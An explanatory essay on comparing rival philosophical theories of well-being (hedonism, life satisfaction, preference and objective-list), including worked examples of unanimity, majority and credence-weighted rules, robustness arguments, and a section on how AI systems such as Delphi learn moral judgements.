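# Triangulating across rival accounts of well-being to depend less on any one moral view

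## Four accounts of well-being and the problem of choosing between them

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for a person in itself. Money is good for most people only because of what it buys, so it is not itself part of their well-being. Well-being also differs from moral goodness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a donation to a development charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but whether it makes the donor better off is an open question. The term also covers what is bad for a person, so someone in unending agony has negative well-being.

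Nearly every moral theory gives well-being some weight, and governments, doctors and charities put great effort into raising it, but there is no agreed account of what it is. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit (1984) in dividing theories of well-being into three families: hedonism, preference (or desire) theories and objective-list theories. Social scientists and policymakers rely heavily on a fourth account, life satisfaction, which philosophers have studied much less.

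### The four theories

Hedonism is the theory that well-being consists in the balance of pleasure over pain. "Pleasure" here includes reading Shakespeare as much as eating a hamburger. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known hedonist of modern times, held that the value of an experience depends mainly on how intense it is and how long it lasts. Hedonism is attractive because it is hard to explain how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. The standard objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you the experiences you most enjoy, such as those of writing a great novel, for the rest of your life. You would not know that none of it was real. Hedonism implies that plugging in would be good for you, and most people recoil from the idea. Hedonists can reply that people recoil because they value real activities for their own sake, a habit worth having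 because it usually brings more pleasure than chasing pleasure directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry treats this reply as strong enough that the machine is not a quick refutation of hedonism.

On the life-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she judges her life as a whole to be going well. L. W. Sumner defended a version of this theory in 1996. Her judgment matters rather than her mood, so a gloomy novelist who thinks her books worth the misery may be doing well. The usual worry is that people adapt to hardship. Someone who has lived with poverty or illness for years may lower her expectations until she calls herself satisfied, yet her condition still seems bad for her. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* notes that critics have responded to this problem in opposite ways, with the economist Amartya Sen arguing for more objective measures and the philosopher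 Daniel Haybron moving towards a view of happiness as a state of mind. It also notes that researchers still dispute how strong the evidence for adaptation is.

According to preference theories, well-being consists in getting what you want. What you want has to actually happen, so if you want to have climbed Everest, a convincing dream of the summit does nothing for you. This is how the theory avoids the experience machine objection. Preference theories are popular in large part because of economics. Pleasures are private and hard to compare between people, but economists could observe choices and use them to work out how each person ranks the options. The problem is that people want things for bad reasons, or for no reason. In one stock example, an orphan who grew up in a monastery chooses to stay there as a monk because he has no idea what it would be like to work outside as a cook or a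 gardener.

A natural repair is to count only the desires a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. This resolves the case of the monk, but not John Rawls's example of a brilliant and fully informed mathematician whose overriding desire is to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her, and at that point there are few further arguments to offer on either side.

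Preference theory and life-satisfaction theory may also be less independent than listing them separately suggests. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), a primer from the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that looks for effective ways to raise well-being, points out that being satisfied with your life might just mean that your life meets your overall desires about it.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things benefit people whatever their attitude to them. Health, knowledge, friendship and success are common entries. Some theorists say these goods are on the list because they perfect human nature, others say it is because they meet basic needs, and others offer no further explanation. The standard complaint is that such a theory is élitist, since it can imply that a person's life is going better because of goods, such as learning or accomplishments, that she neither enjoys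 nor wants. Some theorists therefore adopt a hybrid, on which friendship or knowledge benefits a person only if she also likes it or wants it. Others accept that the theory is élitist but maintain that it can still be true.

No experiment will show which account of well-being is correct. Objective-list theorists decide what goes on the list by reflective judgement, meaning they think hard about cases and trust the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that hedonists and preference theorists have no better method. These theorists all think about the same cases and come to different conclusions.

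### Theory, construct and measure

Theories, constructs and measures of well-being are different things. A theory of well-being is a philosophical claim about what well-being consists in. A construct is the property a researcher sets out to measure, such as life satisfaction. A measure is the instrument used to quantify the construct, such as a survey question with answers from 0 to 10.

Suppose Ruth is sixty and naturally cheerful, and she enjoys most of her days. When she thinks about her life as a whole, she is dissatisfied because she meant to be a musician and gave it up. Last year her employer offered her a choice of posts, and she got her first choice, a part-time job near her sister. She also has serious heart disease.

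| Theory | Construct | A possible measure | Ruth's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasantness of experience | Ratings of mood at random moments in the day | High |
| Life-satisfaction theory | Her judgement of her life as a whole | "How satisfied are you with your life?", 0 to 10 | Low |
| Preference theory | How far she gets what she ranks highest | Her ranking of the posts, set against the post she got | High |
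| Objective-list theory | Goods such as health, knowledge and friendship | A clinical assessment of her health | Low |

All four results can be accurate. Nobody has misread an instrument and Ruth has not lied, so a larger sample or a better questionnaire would not resolve the conflict. The disagreement is about which of the four properties counts as well-being.

Other mistakes are possible at each step. A measure can fail to capture its construct, as when someone gives an interviewer a flattering answer. A construct can also fall short of the theory behind it. A health assessment covers one item on an objective list but leaves out others, such as friendship, and Ruth's employer asked her to rank jobs, though she may care most about something no employer could offer. Nor does the choice at one step determine the choice at the next. A researcher who believes in hedonism might still use a life-satisfaction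 question because it is cheap to ask and the answers tend to rise and fall with people's moods.

Different disciplines use different constructs of well-being. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, counts three in psychology alone. Some psychologists study the balance of positive over negative emotion, which they sample through the day. Others ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. A third group studies flourishing, which includes strengths such as competence, good relationships, achievement and a sense of purpose. Mainstream economists study the preferences that people's choices reveal, and development economists use objective indicators of the quality of life. Flourishing research is a little hard to classify because its goods come from the objective-list tradition, but psychologists measure them by asking people about themselves,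 and how competent someone feels may differ from how competent she is.

### Mixed claims

A sentence like "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being", which Alexandrova takes from work by the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues, looks like ordinary social science. She calls it a mixed claim. On her definition, a hypothesis is mixed if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
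2. At least one of its variables has a definition that presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement about the nature of that variable.

"Prudential" means concerned with what is good for a person, and this is the kind of value that matters most in research on well-being.

In the commuting example, the value judgement enters through the measure of well-being. Timing a commute and calculating the statistical association don't require a view of the good life. A researcher who records how commuters feel during the day treats well-being as pleasant experience, while a colleague who asks them to rate their lives treats it as satisfaction. The two can get different answers about commuting without either having made a mistake.

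Scientists can make this judgement without realising it. Alexandrova distinguishes between a scientist who adopts a measure because she thinks it reflects well-being better than its rivals and one who uses the questionnaire that the founders of her field happened to choose. The second scientist has still adopted the founders' view of well-being.

It also limits in advance what the research can find. In Alexandrova's example, a psychologist who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires can never discover a constant complainer whose life is going well. Purely hedonic measures rule out a tortured artist who is doing well despite her suffering, no matter how warmly she endorses her life.

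Some scientists reply that happiness, satisfaction and a sense of flourishing go together closely enough that researchers can choose between them for convenience. Alexandrova answers in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* that income relates differently to different aspects of people's experience, so the importance of money depends on the construct. Philosophers also dispute whether careful rewording could remove the value judgement from mixed claims. But researchers and journalists ordinarily state findings about well-being in terms that assume a view of what well-being is.

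### Learning from facts instead of opinions

People who want AI systems to make sound moral judgements face a similar difficulty. The obvious way to teach a machine ethics is to show it many human moral judgements, but it may only learn to reproduce them.

Delphi, a language model introduced by Jiang and colleagues in 2021, is the clearest case. Its training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.75 million human moral judgements, which according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. Given a short description of a situation ("killing a bear to save your child"), Delphi returns a verdict ("It's okay"). Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) explain in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that this kind of training teaches a model how probable each judgement is for a given situation. At best, the model's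 answers would match a poll of the population that supplied the data, taken at the time they supplied it.

So a moral error that the whole population shares would never show up as an error. A model trained in the same way on the judgements of slave-owners would score highly by labelling slavery acceptable, and better training would make it do so more reliably.

Newer systems learn in other ways, but the same worry applies to them. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that what is now called AI ethics reflects the moral principles of the people who build the systems, partly because human raters steer the models towards the answers they prefer. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. This closer match is moral progress only if those human values are right.

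Removing the human labels does not obviously remove the circularity. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) used an algorithm that labels moral cases by looking for internal coherence in a model's own judgements, without human supervision. Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on human labels, or better. This suggests that language models already have a good deal of latent moral competence before anyone tries to teach them ethics. But the models had already been trained on vast amounts of human writing, and the benchmarks used to score them, including the Norm Bank, consist of human judgements.

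Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, contrast two machines. One, like a weather model, simulates how people form moral judgements, limitations and flaws included, and predicts what they will conclude. The other, like a microscope, detects moral properties that people have overlooked. The second machine makes sense only if such properties exist. This is the view of naturalist moral realists, who hold that moral facts are natural facts with effects in the world. *Against Coercion* (2026) states a bolder hope: if moral values are objective, a sufficiently capable AI could discover them for itself, whether or not its designers liked the result.

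This hope looks most practical for well-being. If what is right depends at least partly on how people's lives go, and how their lives go is a natural fact, then an AI could learn from a great deal of evidence besides records of moral opinion. Researchers have followed people through illness, unemployment, divorce and long commutes. An AI could study how these things affect people without asking anyone whether they are wrong.

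But it could not begin until someone had decided what to count as well-being. An AI that learns from life-satisfaction scores will learn what raises those scores, and it might reach different conclusions about money if it learned from mood ratings instead. The designers removed human judgement from the training labels, but the choice of outcome still depends on it, and it is harder to notice there.

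Triangulation is a proposal for avoiding that choice. The term comes from surveying, where the position of a distant point is fixed by sighting it from more than one place. For well-being, the AI accepts a finding only if it holds on hedonic, life-satisfaction, preference and objective-list measures alike. If people with long commutes are in worse moods, less satisfied with their lives, farther from what they would choose and in poorer health, then commuting is bad for them on any of the four theories, and nobody has to say which theory is true. The procedure does not help determine whether Ruth is doing well.

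The Happier Lives Institute notes that a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved has high well-being on every plausible theory, and that the theories often agree on what leads to well-being. It adds that how much they disagree in practice is an empirical question, which nobody can settle without a valid measure for each theory.

Whether triangulation can achieve what its supporters want depends on three questions. What does agreement between the measures prove, given that several could agree because they share a flaw? How often do they agree when a decision depends on it? And is the choice of these four constructs neutral, or does whoever chooses them take a moral side before any data come in?

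## How findings are compared across measures

Triangulation works on one question at a time. Suppose a city council has money for one programme to help adults who have been out of work for a year. It could fund a job-placement scheme (A), a course of talking therapy (B) or vouchers for restaurants and entertainment (C), or it could do nothing. The council wants to know which option would do most for the recipients' well-being, and it would rather not adopt a theory of well-being.

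### The procedure

The council first decides who the recipients are, which options are available and when it will look at the results. The timing matters because the pleasure of a restaurant voucher may be gone within a week, while a job can take months to change anything. The council then lists the constructs, say the usual four: pleasantness of experience, life satisfaction, preference and objective goods.

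Each construct then needs a measure. In *Measuring Well-Being for Public Policy; Doing without Theory*, Hersch (2016) complains that social scientists often give no clear reason for choosing one instrument over another, because they conflate the concept with the measure.

Preferences are awkward to measure. Researchers can easily ask people what they would pay for a programme, but rich people will offer more than poor people for something they want no more strongly. One alternative is equivalent income, the income at which a person would find life with good health and no unemployment as good as her actual life. Two people who earn the same can have very different equivalent incomes if one of them is ill and cares a great deal about her health. To calculate equivalent income, researchers need to know how people trade income against health and work. Decancq and Neumann (2014) point out in *Does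 the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically* that existing surveys rarely record this, so researchers have to estimate it.

Researchers then estimate the effect of each programme on each measure, preferably in one trial with the same recipients. If the mood ratings came from one city and the health records from another, a conflict between them might only reflect a difference between the cities. Finally, the researchers apply a rule for comparing the separate results, which may or may not produce a verdict, and report the findings that pass it.

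The council should write all of this down before the data arrive. Someone who chooses the measures afterwards can leave out any that disagree, and then almost any finding will look convergent.

### Four kinds of agreement

Measures can agree on the direction of an effect, its size, the ranking of several options, or which people are worst off.

Agreement on direction is the weakest form of agreement between measures. If therapy raises both mood and life satisfaction, the two measures agree on direction, even if mood improves a lot and life satisfaction hardly moves. This shows that therapy is better than nothing on both measures, but not that it is better than a job-placement scheme. Suppose both measures show that ten programmes all help. With doing nothing as an eleventh option, there are 55 pairs to compare, and agreement on direction settles only the ten that compare a programme with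 doing nothing. Those ten comparisons are also the least useful, because the money could nearly always be spent on something else.

A ranking of programmes contains more information than the direction of each programme's effect. If the measures agree on the whole ranking, with doing nothing included as an option, they must also agree on the direction of every effect. But they can agree that two programmes are both better than doing nothing and still disagree about which of the two is better.

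Researchers need a common unit to tell whether measures agree on the size of an effect. They often use standard deviations, which describe how widely scores on a measure are spread across the population. This puts mood and health on scales that look alike, but half a standard deviation of mood may matter much more or much less to a person than half a standard deviation of health.

Two measures can both show that a programme helps everyone who takes part but still rank different people as worst off. Ruth, the cheerful woman with heart disease who regrets giving up music, is doing well by her mood ratings but badly by her life satisfaction. A council that wanted to help the neediest residents would include her if it went by life satisfaction but not if it went by mood. Agreement about who is worst off can be rare. Decancq and Neumann compared five measures on German survey data and found that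 less than 1% of people were in the bottom tenth on all five.

### The unanimity rule

Under the unanimity rule, one option counts as better than another only if it scores higher on every measure in the set. The rule applies Amartya Sen's work on partial orderings, rankings that can leave some pairs of options unranked.

To state it formally, treat the ranking on each measure as a set of ordered pairs. The pair (x, y) belongs to the set for a measure if x scores higher than y on that measure. With n measures there are n such sets, R₁ to Rₙ, and the unanimous ranking R is their intersection, meaning the pairs that appear in all of them:

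R = R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₙ

R is always consistent, because if x beats y on every measure and y beats z on every measure, then x beats z on every measure. But R is often incomplete, because it leaves out any pair that is missing from even one of the sets.

Adding a measure can therefore remove verdicts from the unanimous ranking but never add one. If the new measure's set of pairs is Rₙ₊₁, the unanimous ranking becomes R ∩ Rₙ₊₁, which contains only pairs already in R.

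As measures are added, the share of pairs they all rank the same way can fall quickly. If each measure ranked a pair of options by an independent coin toss, two measures would agree on about half of all pairs, four on about one in eight, and eight on about one in 128. Real measures of well-being tend to rise and fall together, so they should agree more often than this. Even so, Decancq and Neumann expect that when there are many dimensions, one person will rarely be worse off than another on all of them, so they call this kind of comparison a non-starter for policy.

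(Economists often use a slightly looser rule, on which x beats y if it scores higher on at least one measure and no lower on any. This allows one exception to the result about adding constructs. If two options tie on every existing measure, a new measure can break the tie.)

Rules of this kind are common in economics. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) note that economists who cannot settle on one formula for social welfare often rely on the rankings that every admissible formula supports. The best-known example is the Pareto ranking, on which a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The Pareto ranking requires agreement between different people's rankings, while triangulation requires agreement between the rankings given by different measures of the same people's well-being.

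Sen sees incomplete rankings as a normal part of careful thought. In *The importance of incompleteness*, he asks how incompleteness arises in rational reflection and what it implies for prudential decisions, ethical judgments and theories of justice. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, apply his argument to cases such as pandemic response and global environmental policy, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. They propose that a partial ranking can still lead to practical solutions, and that requiring a complete one is often too demanding.

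### Three programmes and the option of doing nothing

Here are some invented results for the council's programmes. Each score is the change after a year, in standard deviations, compared with doing nothing.

| Option | Hedonic | Life satisfaction | Preference | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: job placement | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| B: talking therapy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C: vouchers | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
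| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern is plausible. Most recipients want a job and think better of their lives once they have one, but the jobs are dull and their mood hardly changes. Therapy improves mood a lot, though many recipients would not have chosen it. The restaurant vouchers are popular, but the meals are slightly bad for people's health.

Counting doing nothing, the four options form six pairs. A and B each beat doing nothing on all four measures, but C does not, because it scores −0.1 on the objective list. B beats both A and C on three measures but loses to both on preference. A beats C on three measures but loses on the hedonic one. All four measures therefore agree on two of the six pairs.

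This is enough to rule out doing nothing, but not to choose a programme. It doesn't even rule out C, since neither of the other programmes beats C on every measure. The result also depends a good deal on the list of constructs, because B would beat every other option if the council dropped the preference measure.

An unranked pair differs from a tie. If A and B were equally good, any improvement to A would make it better than B. But if each of A's scores rose by 0.05, A would still score lower than B on three measures and higher on the fourth, so the pair would stay unranked.

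### When the scores are uncertain

The table shows the scores as exact, but in a real trial they would come with error. Suppose A's hedonic score of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.08. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.06 to 0.26, so the trial has neither detected an effect on mood nor ruled one out.

"No detectable effect" is therefore not agreement. A cautious researcher would report that A beats doing nothing on three measures and that the hedonic result is undetermined. It would be careless to treat that result as compatible with a favourable verdict, because the noisier a measure was, the less often it would count against an option. With the same standard error, C's score of −0.1 on the objective list is also indistinguishable from zero, so under this rule C would be judged an improvement on all the evidence, even though the best estimate on that measure is that it slightly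 harms people.

The cautious rule can miss programmes that improve all four measures. Suppose a programme does raise all four and the trial has an 80% chance of detecting each effect. If the errors are independent, the chance of detecting all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the trial would miss unanimity more often than it found it. A larger sample would reduce this problem, but it would not resolve a real conflict like the one between A and B.

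Sometimes the council may want to show that a programme does no harm on some measure, which is different from failing to detect harm. To do this, it has to choose a margin in advance, say 0.05, and check that the confidence interval excludes any harm larger than that. The margin can't be derived statistically, because someone has to decide how much harm to people's health is too little to matter.

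### What to do when the measures disagree

Some disagreements come from weak evidence. The philosopher Daniel Hausman treats people's choices as evidence of what is good for them only when they have true beliefs about the options, are competent judges of what benefits them, and are choosing for their own benefit. Recipients who have never tried therapy may have false beliefs about it. If so, B's low preference score is poor evidence against B, and better-informed recipients might rank it higher.

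Hersch, in *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, doubts that this is enough for the council. Life-satisfaction scores and objective indicators are also trustworthy under certain conditions, and when those conditions hold, there is no reason to trust choices alone. Several measures can then be trustworthy and still support different policies. In one of his examples, a study of colonoscopy patients, measures based on experience gave different results from measures based on memory. It is also possible that the conditions won't hold for any measure. So checking the evidence will remove some conflicts, but the council also needs a policy for the ones that remain.

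It could report only the two unanimous verdicts, which would avoid taking a view about which theory is right. But the council still has to decide what to do with the money, and if it changes course only on a unanimous verdict, its current policy has an advantage. If it has handed out vouchers for years, the vouchers stay because neither A nor B beats C on all four measures, even though B does better on every measure except preference. If the council had started with therapy, therapy would stay for the same reason.

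Silence therefore depends on the value judgement that a gain on most measures doesn't justify a change if there is a loss on one, however small. It also lets a theory that the council finds barely credible block a change as easily as the theory it finds most convincing. The council could avoid favouring the status quo by treating every unbeaten programme as acceptable and drawing lots, but it might then end up with the vouchers. Hersch thinks that being able to rule out some policies counts as guidance only in a permissive sense, and that an account which offers very little guidance may not be adequate for policy at all.

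Majority rule gives each measure one vote. B beats both A and C by three votes to one, A beats C by three to one, and C beats doing nothing by three to one. The complete ranking is therefore B, A, C, then doing nothing. The study of such voting rules goes back to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Borda and Condorcet, whom Sen (1999) discusses in his Nobel lecture.

The clear ranking is partly luck, because majority preferences can form a cycle, as Condorcet found. Suppose one measure ranks three options X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and a third Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two votes to one, so there is no best option. With an even number of measures, there can also be ties.

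Majority rule also ignores the size of the differences. A leads B by 0.3 on preference, while B leads A by only 0.1 on life satisfaction and 0.1 on the objective list, yet each lead counts as one vote. The rule also requires a judgement about what deserves a vote. If the council added three more preference measures that favoured A, A would beat B by four votes to three, without any new information about how the programmes affect people. Duplicates like these don't affect unanimity, because intersecting a ranking with a copy of itself changes nothing. The usual list of constructs may already give one theory two votes, since life-satisfaction theory may turn out to be a form of preference theory.

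Another possibility is to weight each measure by the council's credence in the corresponding theory, meaning how probable it thinks the theory is. The value of an option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the credence:

V(x) = p₁s₁(x) + p₂s₂(x) + p₃s₃(x) + p₄s₄(x)

Here s₁(x) to s₄(x) are the option's four scores, and the credences p₁ to p₄ add up to 1. Unlike majority rule, this takes account of how large the differences are. It always produces a complete ranking, apart from exact ties, and it never overturns a unanimous verdict. But the winner depends on the credences:

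| Credences (hedonism, life satisfaction, preference, objective list) | A | B | C | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.400 | 0.175 | B |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.31 | A |
| 0.4, 0, 0.6, 0 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.36 | C |

Each of the three programmes ranks first under some view of well-being. If the council gives preference theory a credence of p and divides the rest equally between the other theories, A ranks above B when p is greater than 0.4. The council cannot use a survey or trial to settle whether its credence should be above or below 0.4.

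The calculation also assumes that a standard deviation is worth the same on every measure. If a standard deviation of preference were worth three times as much as a standard deviation of anything else, A would beat B even with equal credences. So the council needs to judge how the theories' units compare as well as how likely each theory is to be true.

Researchers face much the same choices when they build a composite index of well-being, a single number that combines several dimensions of a person's life. Decancq and Neumann explain that such an index needs a common scale, a weight for each dimension and a decision about how far a good score on one dimension can make up for a bad score on another. Many researchers use equal weights, while others derive them from the data with a statistical procedure. Decancq and Neumann quote the economist Brandolini's warning against handing an algorithm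 "a fundamentally normative task".

Silence, majority rule and credence weighting all leave the decision with the council. In *Normative Foundations for Well-Being Policy*, Haybron and Tiberius (2012) would give much of that decision to the people the policy is meant to benefit. They argue that, out of respect for these people, a government must not assume any theory of well-being and should promote whatever these people see as good for themselves, such as pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for an Aristotelian. They call this view pragmatic subjectivism. It counts only "personal welfare values", the values people take to bear on their own well-being, and so excludes passing wants and values that concern only other people.

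Unlike preference theory, which is a claim about what well-being is, pragmatic subjectivism is a claim about what a government may assume, so someone who believes in an objective list could accept it. To apply it, the council would need more than the table of scores. It would need to know which recipients hold which values and how each programme affects those recipients. It would then need some way to add up the gains of people who care about different things. Haybron and Tiberius accept that there is no canonical way to establish what a person values, so some questions will have no definite answer even with good data.

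Hersch poses a dilemma for pragmatic subjectivism. Haybron and Tiberius think the major theories agree in practice about what matters most for most people, such as health, enjoyment and freedom from suffering. If policy keeps to these goods, any of the theories would lead to the right policy, and pragmatic subjectivism is redundant. If policy goes further, people's own values may be mistaken, and nobody can tell how often without a standard to check them against. The obvious standard is a theory of well-being, but Haybron and Tiberius have ruled that out. They also need a way to separate people's values about their own welfare from their other values, and Hersch objects that they put this off as a practical matter.

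The dilemma is strongest if the aim is to find out what is good for people. But Haybron and Tiberius appeal mainly to respect, and a government can have reason to defer to people's values without being sure that those values are correct. Accepting this reply means no longer treating the result as evidence about well-being. An AI that followed this rule would again be learning what people think is good, although each person's opinion would decide only her own case.

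Hersch proposes instead to combine the theories before measuring anything. He takes what he regards as the core commitment of each family of theories and counts only what satisfies all of them. A person must experience something, she must endorse the experience, and what she experiences must be real. For policy purposes, well-being therefore consists in "endorsed veridical experiences". He compares this to three friends choosing a sport to watch. One likes ball games, another dislikes physical contact and the third prefers team sports, so they settle on volleyball.

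With a single construct, the council would no longer have four rankings to reconcile, but it would still have to find a measure for that construct. The value judgement is now made in defining the construct. If a scientist's work leads to a cure and she never hears of it, the achievement adds nothing to her well-being on this account, though some objective-list theorists would say that it does. A hedonist has to accept that a pleasure based on a delusion adds nothing to well-being. Hersch offers his account as a compromise good enough to guide policy. He does not claim that it is true, and he leaves open whether a different compromise would be better.

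## What agreement between measures shows

On the council's figures, job placement beats doing nothing on all four measures. Most people would find this reassuring, and they could give two reasons. The first, the measurement argument, is that when several instruments could each have gone wrong in their own way but give the same reading, that reading is probably right. The second, the theory-by-theory argument, is that if job placement improves people's lives on every theory of well-being that might be true, the council doesn't need to know which theory is true. People call both "triangulation", but they rest on different assumptions. The measurement argument is more familiar and more powerful, but it mostly doesn't apply to rival accounts of well-being.

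### Several instruments, one target

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a formal test for checking one measure against another in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and compare all the correlations. Two measures of one trait should correlate strongly even if the methods differ, as when a person reports her own mood and her friends also judge it. Measures of different traits should correlate less, even if the method is the same. If people's reports of their mood correlate more strongly with their reports of their health than with their friends' ratings of their mood, the questionnaire probably accounts for a good part of the scores.

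Biologists reached a similar idea through mathematical models. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) traces the philosophical discussion to Richard Levins, who asked in 1966 how anyone could trust a model of predators and prey when all such models contain false simplifications. Levins suggested building several models that share one biological assumption but make different simplifications, and wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". A result that appears in all the models is unlikely to depend on any one simplification.

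The philosopher William Wimsatt supplied the arithmetic in 1981. If n instruments each go wrong with probability p, and they go wrong independently, the probability that all of them go wrong together is pⁿ. Four instruments that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail together once in ten thousand times. (This isn't quite the probability that the agreed result is false, which also depends on how plausible the result was to begin with. If it was as likely as not, and each instrument is right 90% of the time whatever the truth, four favourable readings raise its probability to about 0.9998.)

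This gain depends on independence, and critics soon pointed out that researchers can rarely assume it. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that Levins's models share a biological assumption by design, so they can't be independent. Stegenga and Menon (2017) show in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that even lines of evidence that use different materials and theories can support a hypothesis less together than one of them would alone. This can happen when their agreement suggests a common fault, as when two witnesses use the same odd phrase.

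In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) warned that arguments from agreement can lead to false conclusions, and that different techniques often disagree. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Wendy Parker (2011) examined several arguments that a prediction is true because climate models agree on it. She found that none of them showed that an agreed prediction was likely to be true, or that scientists should be much more confident in it.

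Schupbach thinks we should look for methods that rule out rival explanations, rather than for independent methods. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jittering in water. Brown thought the motion might be peculiar to that species, so he tried other plants. He then ruled out a living force as the cause by testing inorganic powders, including a fragment of the Sphinx. These experiments were far from independent, since they shared a microscope, a liquid and most of the procedure, but each was useful because it eliminated an explanation that the earlier ones had not. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support for a hypothesis if we would expect the same result again under that hypothesis and a different result under some surviving rival.

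This gives the council a practical test. Suppose people report better moods after talking therapy, and it is equally likely that their moods have improved or that they are giving generous answers out of gratitude to the therapist. A second mood questionnaire has about a 90% chance of showing an improvement in either case, so a good result leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Suppose instead that colleagues who don't know about the therapy rate each person's mood, and that these ratings have an 80% chance of improving if the moods have improved and a 20% chance if only the answers have. A good result then moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of a real improvement. Kuorikoski and Marchionni, in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, defend triangulation in the social sciences on similar grounds. They argue that its value lies in controlling for the likely errors and biases of particular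 ways of producing data.

### Four instruments, four targets

All of this assumes that the instruments are meant to detect the same thing. Two thermometers both measure temperature, and Brown's experiments all recorded one kind of motion. But researchers who use rival measures of well-being often aren't trying to measure the same thing. Alexandrova (2017) notes in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science* that opponents in the dispute over how to measure a nation's well-being often openly say that they disagree about values. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who has advocated a measure of emotion, doesn't think that development economists have a faulty instrument for detecting emotions.

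If hedonism is true, a life-satisfaction survey measures something other than well-being, rather than being a second, noisier measure of it. We can learn about well-being from it only to the extent that satisfied people also have pleasant experiences. It is even hard to call any of Ruth's conflicting scores an error, since they can all be accurate.

In Campbell and Fiske's test, a high correlation between measures of different traits is a warning that the measures may not distinguish those traits. Supporters of triangulation want measures of different constructs to agree, so they could count the same correlation as a success.

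A defender could try to restore the single target by treating every measure as a sign of the same thing. Hersch discusses two such attempts in *Well-Being Coherentism*. Erik Angner has suggested that survey answers about satisfaction might be imperfect, indirect measures of how far people's preferences are satisfied. Matthew Adler explored a similar defence but rejected it because he thinks surveys that ask about preferences directly work better. If the council treated all four of its scores as indirect signs of preference satisfaction, it would have one target and could use the measurement argument. But it would also have adopted preference theory, even though it took up triangulation to avoid adopting a theory.

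The measurement argument still applies to measures of the same construct. For example, the council can compare recipients' mood diaries with their colleagues' ratings to find out whether recipients really feel better. If the two agree, that is evidence that the hedonic result is correct.

### A conclusion that follows on every theory

The theory-by-theory argument needs only a standard rule of probability. Let V be the claim that job placement makes the recipients better off than doing nothing. Let T₁ to T₄ be the four theories, stated so that no two can both be true. P(T₁) is the council's credence in the first theory, and P(V given T₁) is the probability that V is true if that theory is. Then:

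P(V) = P(T₁)·P(V given T₁) + … + P(T₄)·P(V given T₄) + P(none)·P(V given none)

The last term covers the possibility that none of the four theories is correct. The council may have no idea how large this term is, but it can't be negative. Leaving it out gives a lower bound:

P(V) ≥ Σ P(T)·P(V given T)

Suppose the council has a credence of 0.25 in hedonism, 0.25 in life-satisfaction theory, 0.2 in preference theory and 0.2 in objective-list theory, with 0.1 left over for "none of these". Suppose also that V has a probability of 0.9 on each of the four, because the trial was good but not perfect. The bound is

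0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.81

The remaining 0.1 could add between 0 and 0.1, so the probability of V lies between 0.81 and 0.91. With the hedonic result alone, the council could guarantee a probability of only 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. This is a lower bound, so job placement might still be very likely to help, but the hedonic result wouldn't establish that for anyone who gives hedonism a credence of only 0.25.

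Each term depends on what is probable if one particular theory is true, given the evidence that bears on the property the theory identifies with well-being. The council adds the terms and never multiplies one error rate by another, so the measures' errors don't need to be independent, provided that each 0.9 is accurate.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, describes a similar case, in which a detective knows that exactly one person in a room witnessed a murder, but not who it was. Everyone in the room names the same suspect. Whoever the witness is, she has named that suspect, so the detective has good reason to believe it. Harris uses the case against Schupbach, whose account needs a hypothesis on which all the sources are reliable, because the detective already knows that no such hypothesis is true. Likewise, at most one of the council's theories is right. Harris adds that the detective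 must have no reason to suspect collusion or bias. Once everyone has spoken, however, collusion matters only if it affected what the real witness said.

Because the theory-by-theory argument doesn't assume independence, its conclusion can never be more certain than the most certain of the separate findings. When all four have a probability of 0.9, the bound can't exceed 0.9 however many theories the council adds. Every extra instrument makes the result more secure in Wimsatt's calculation, but here an extra measure helps only by covering a theory that the council had left out.

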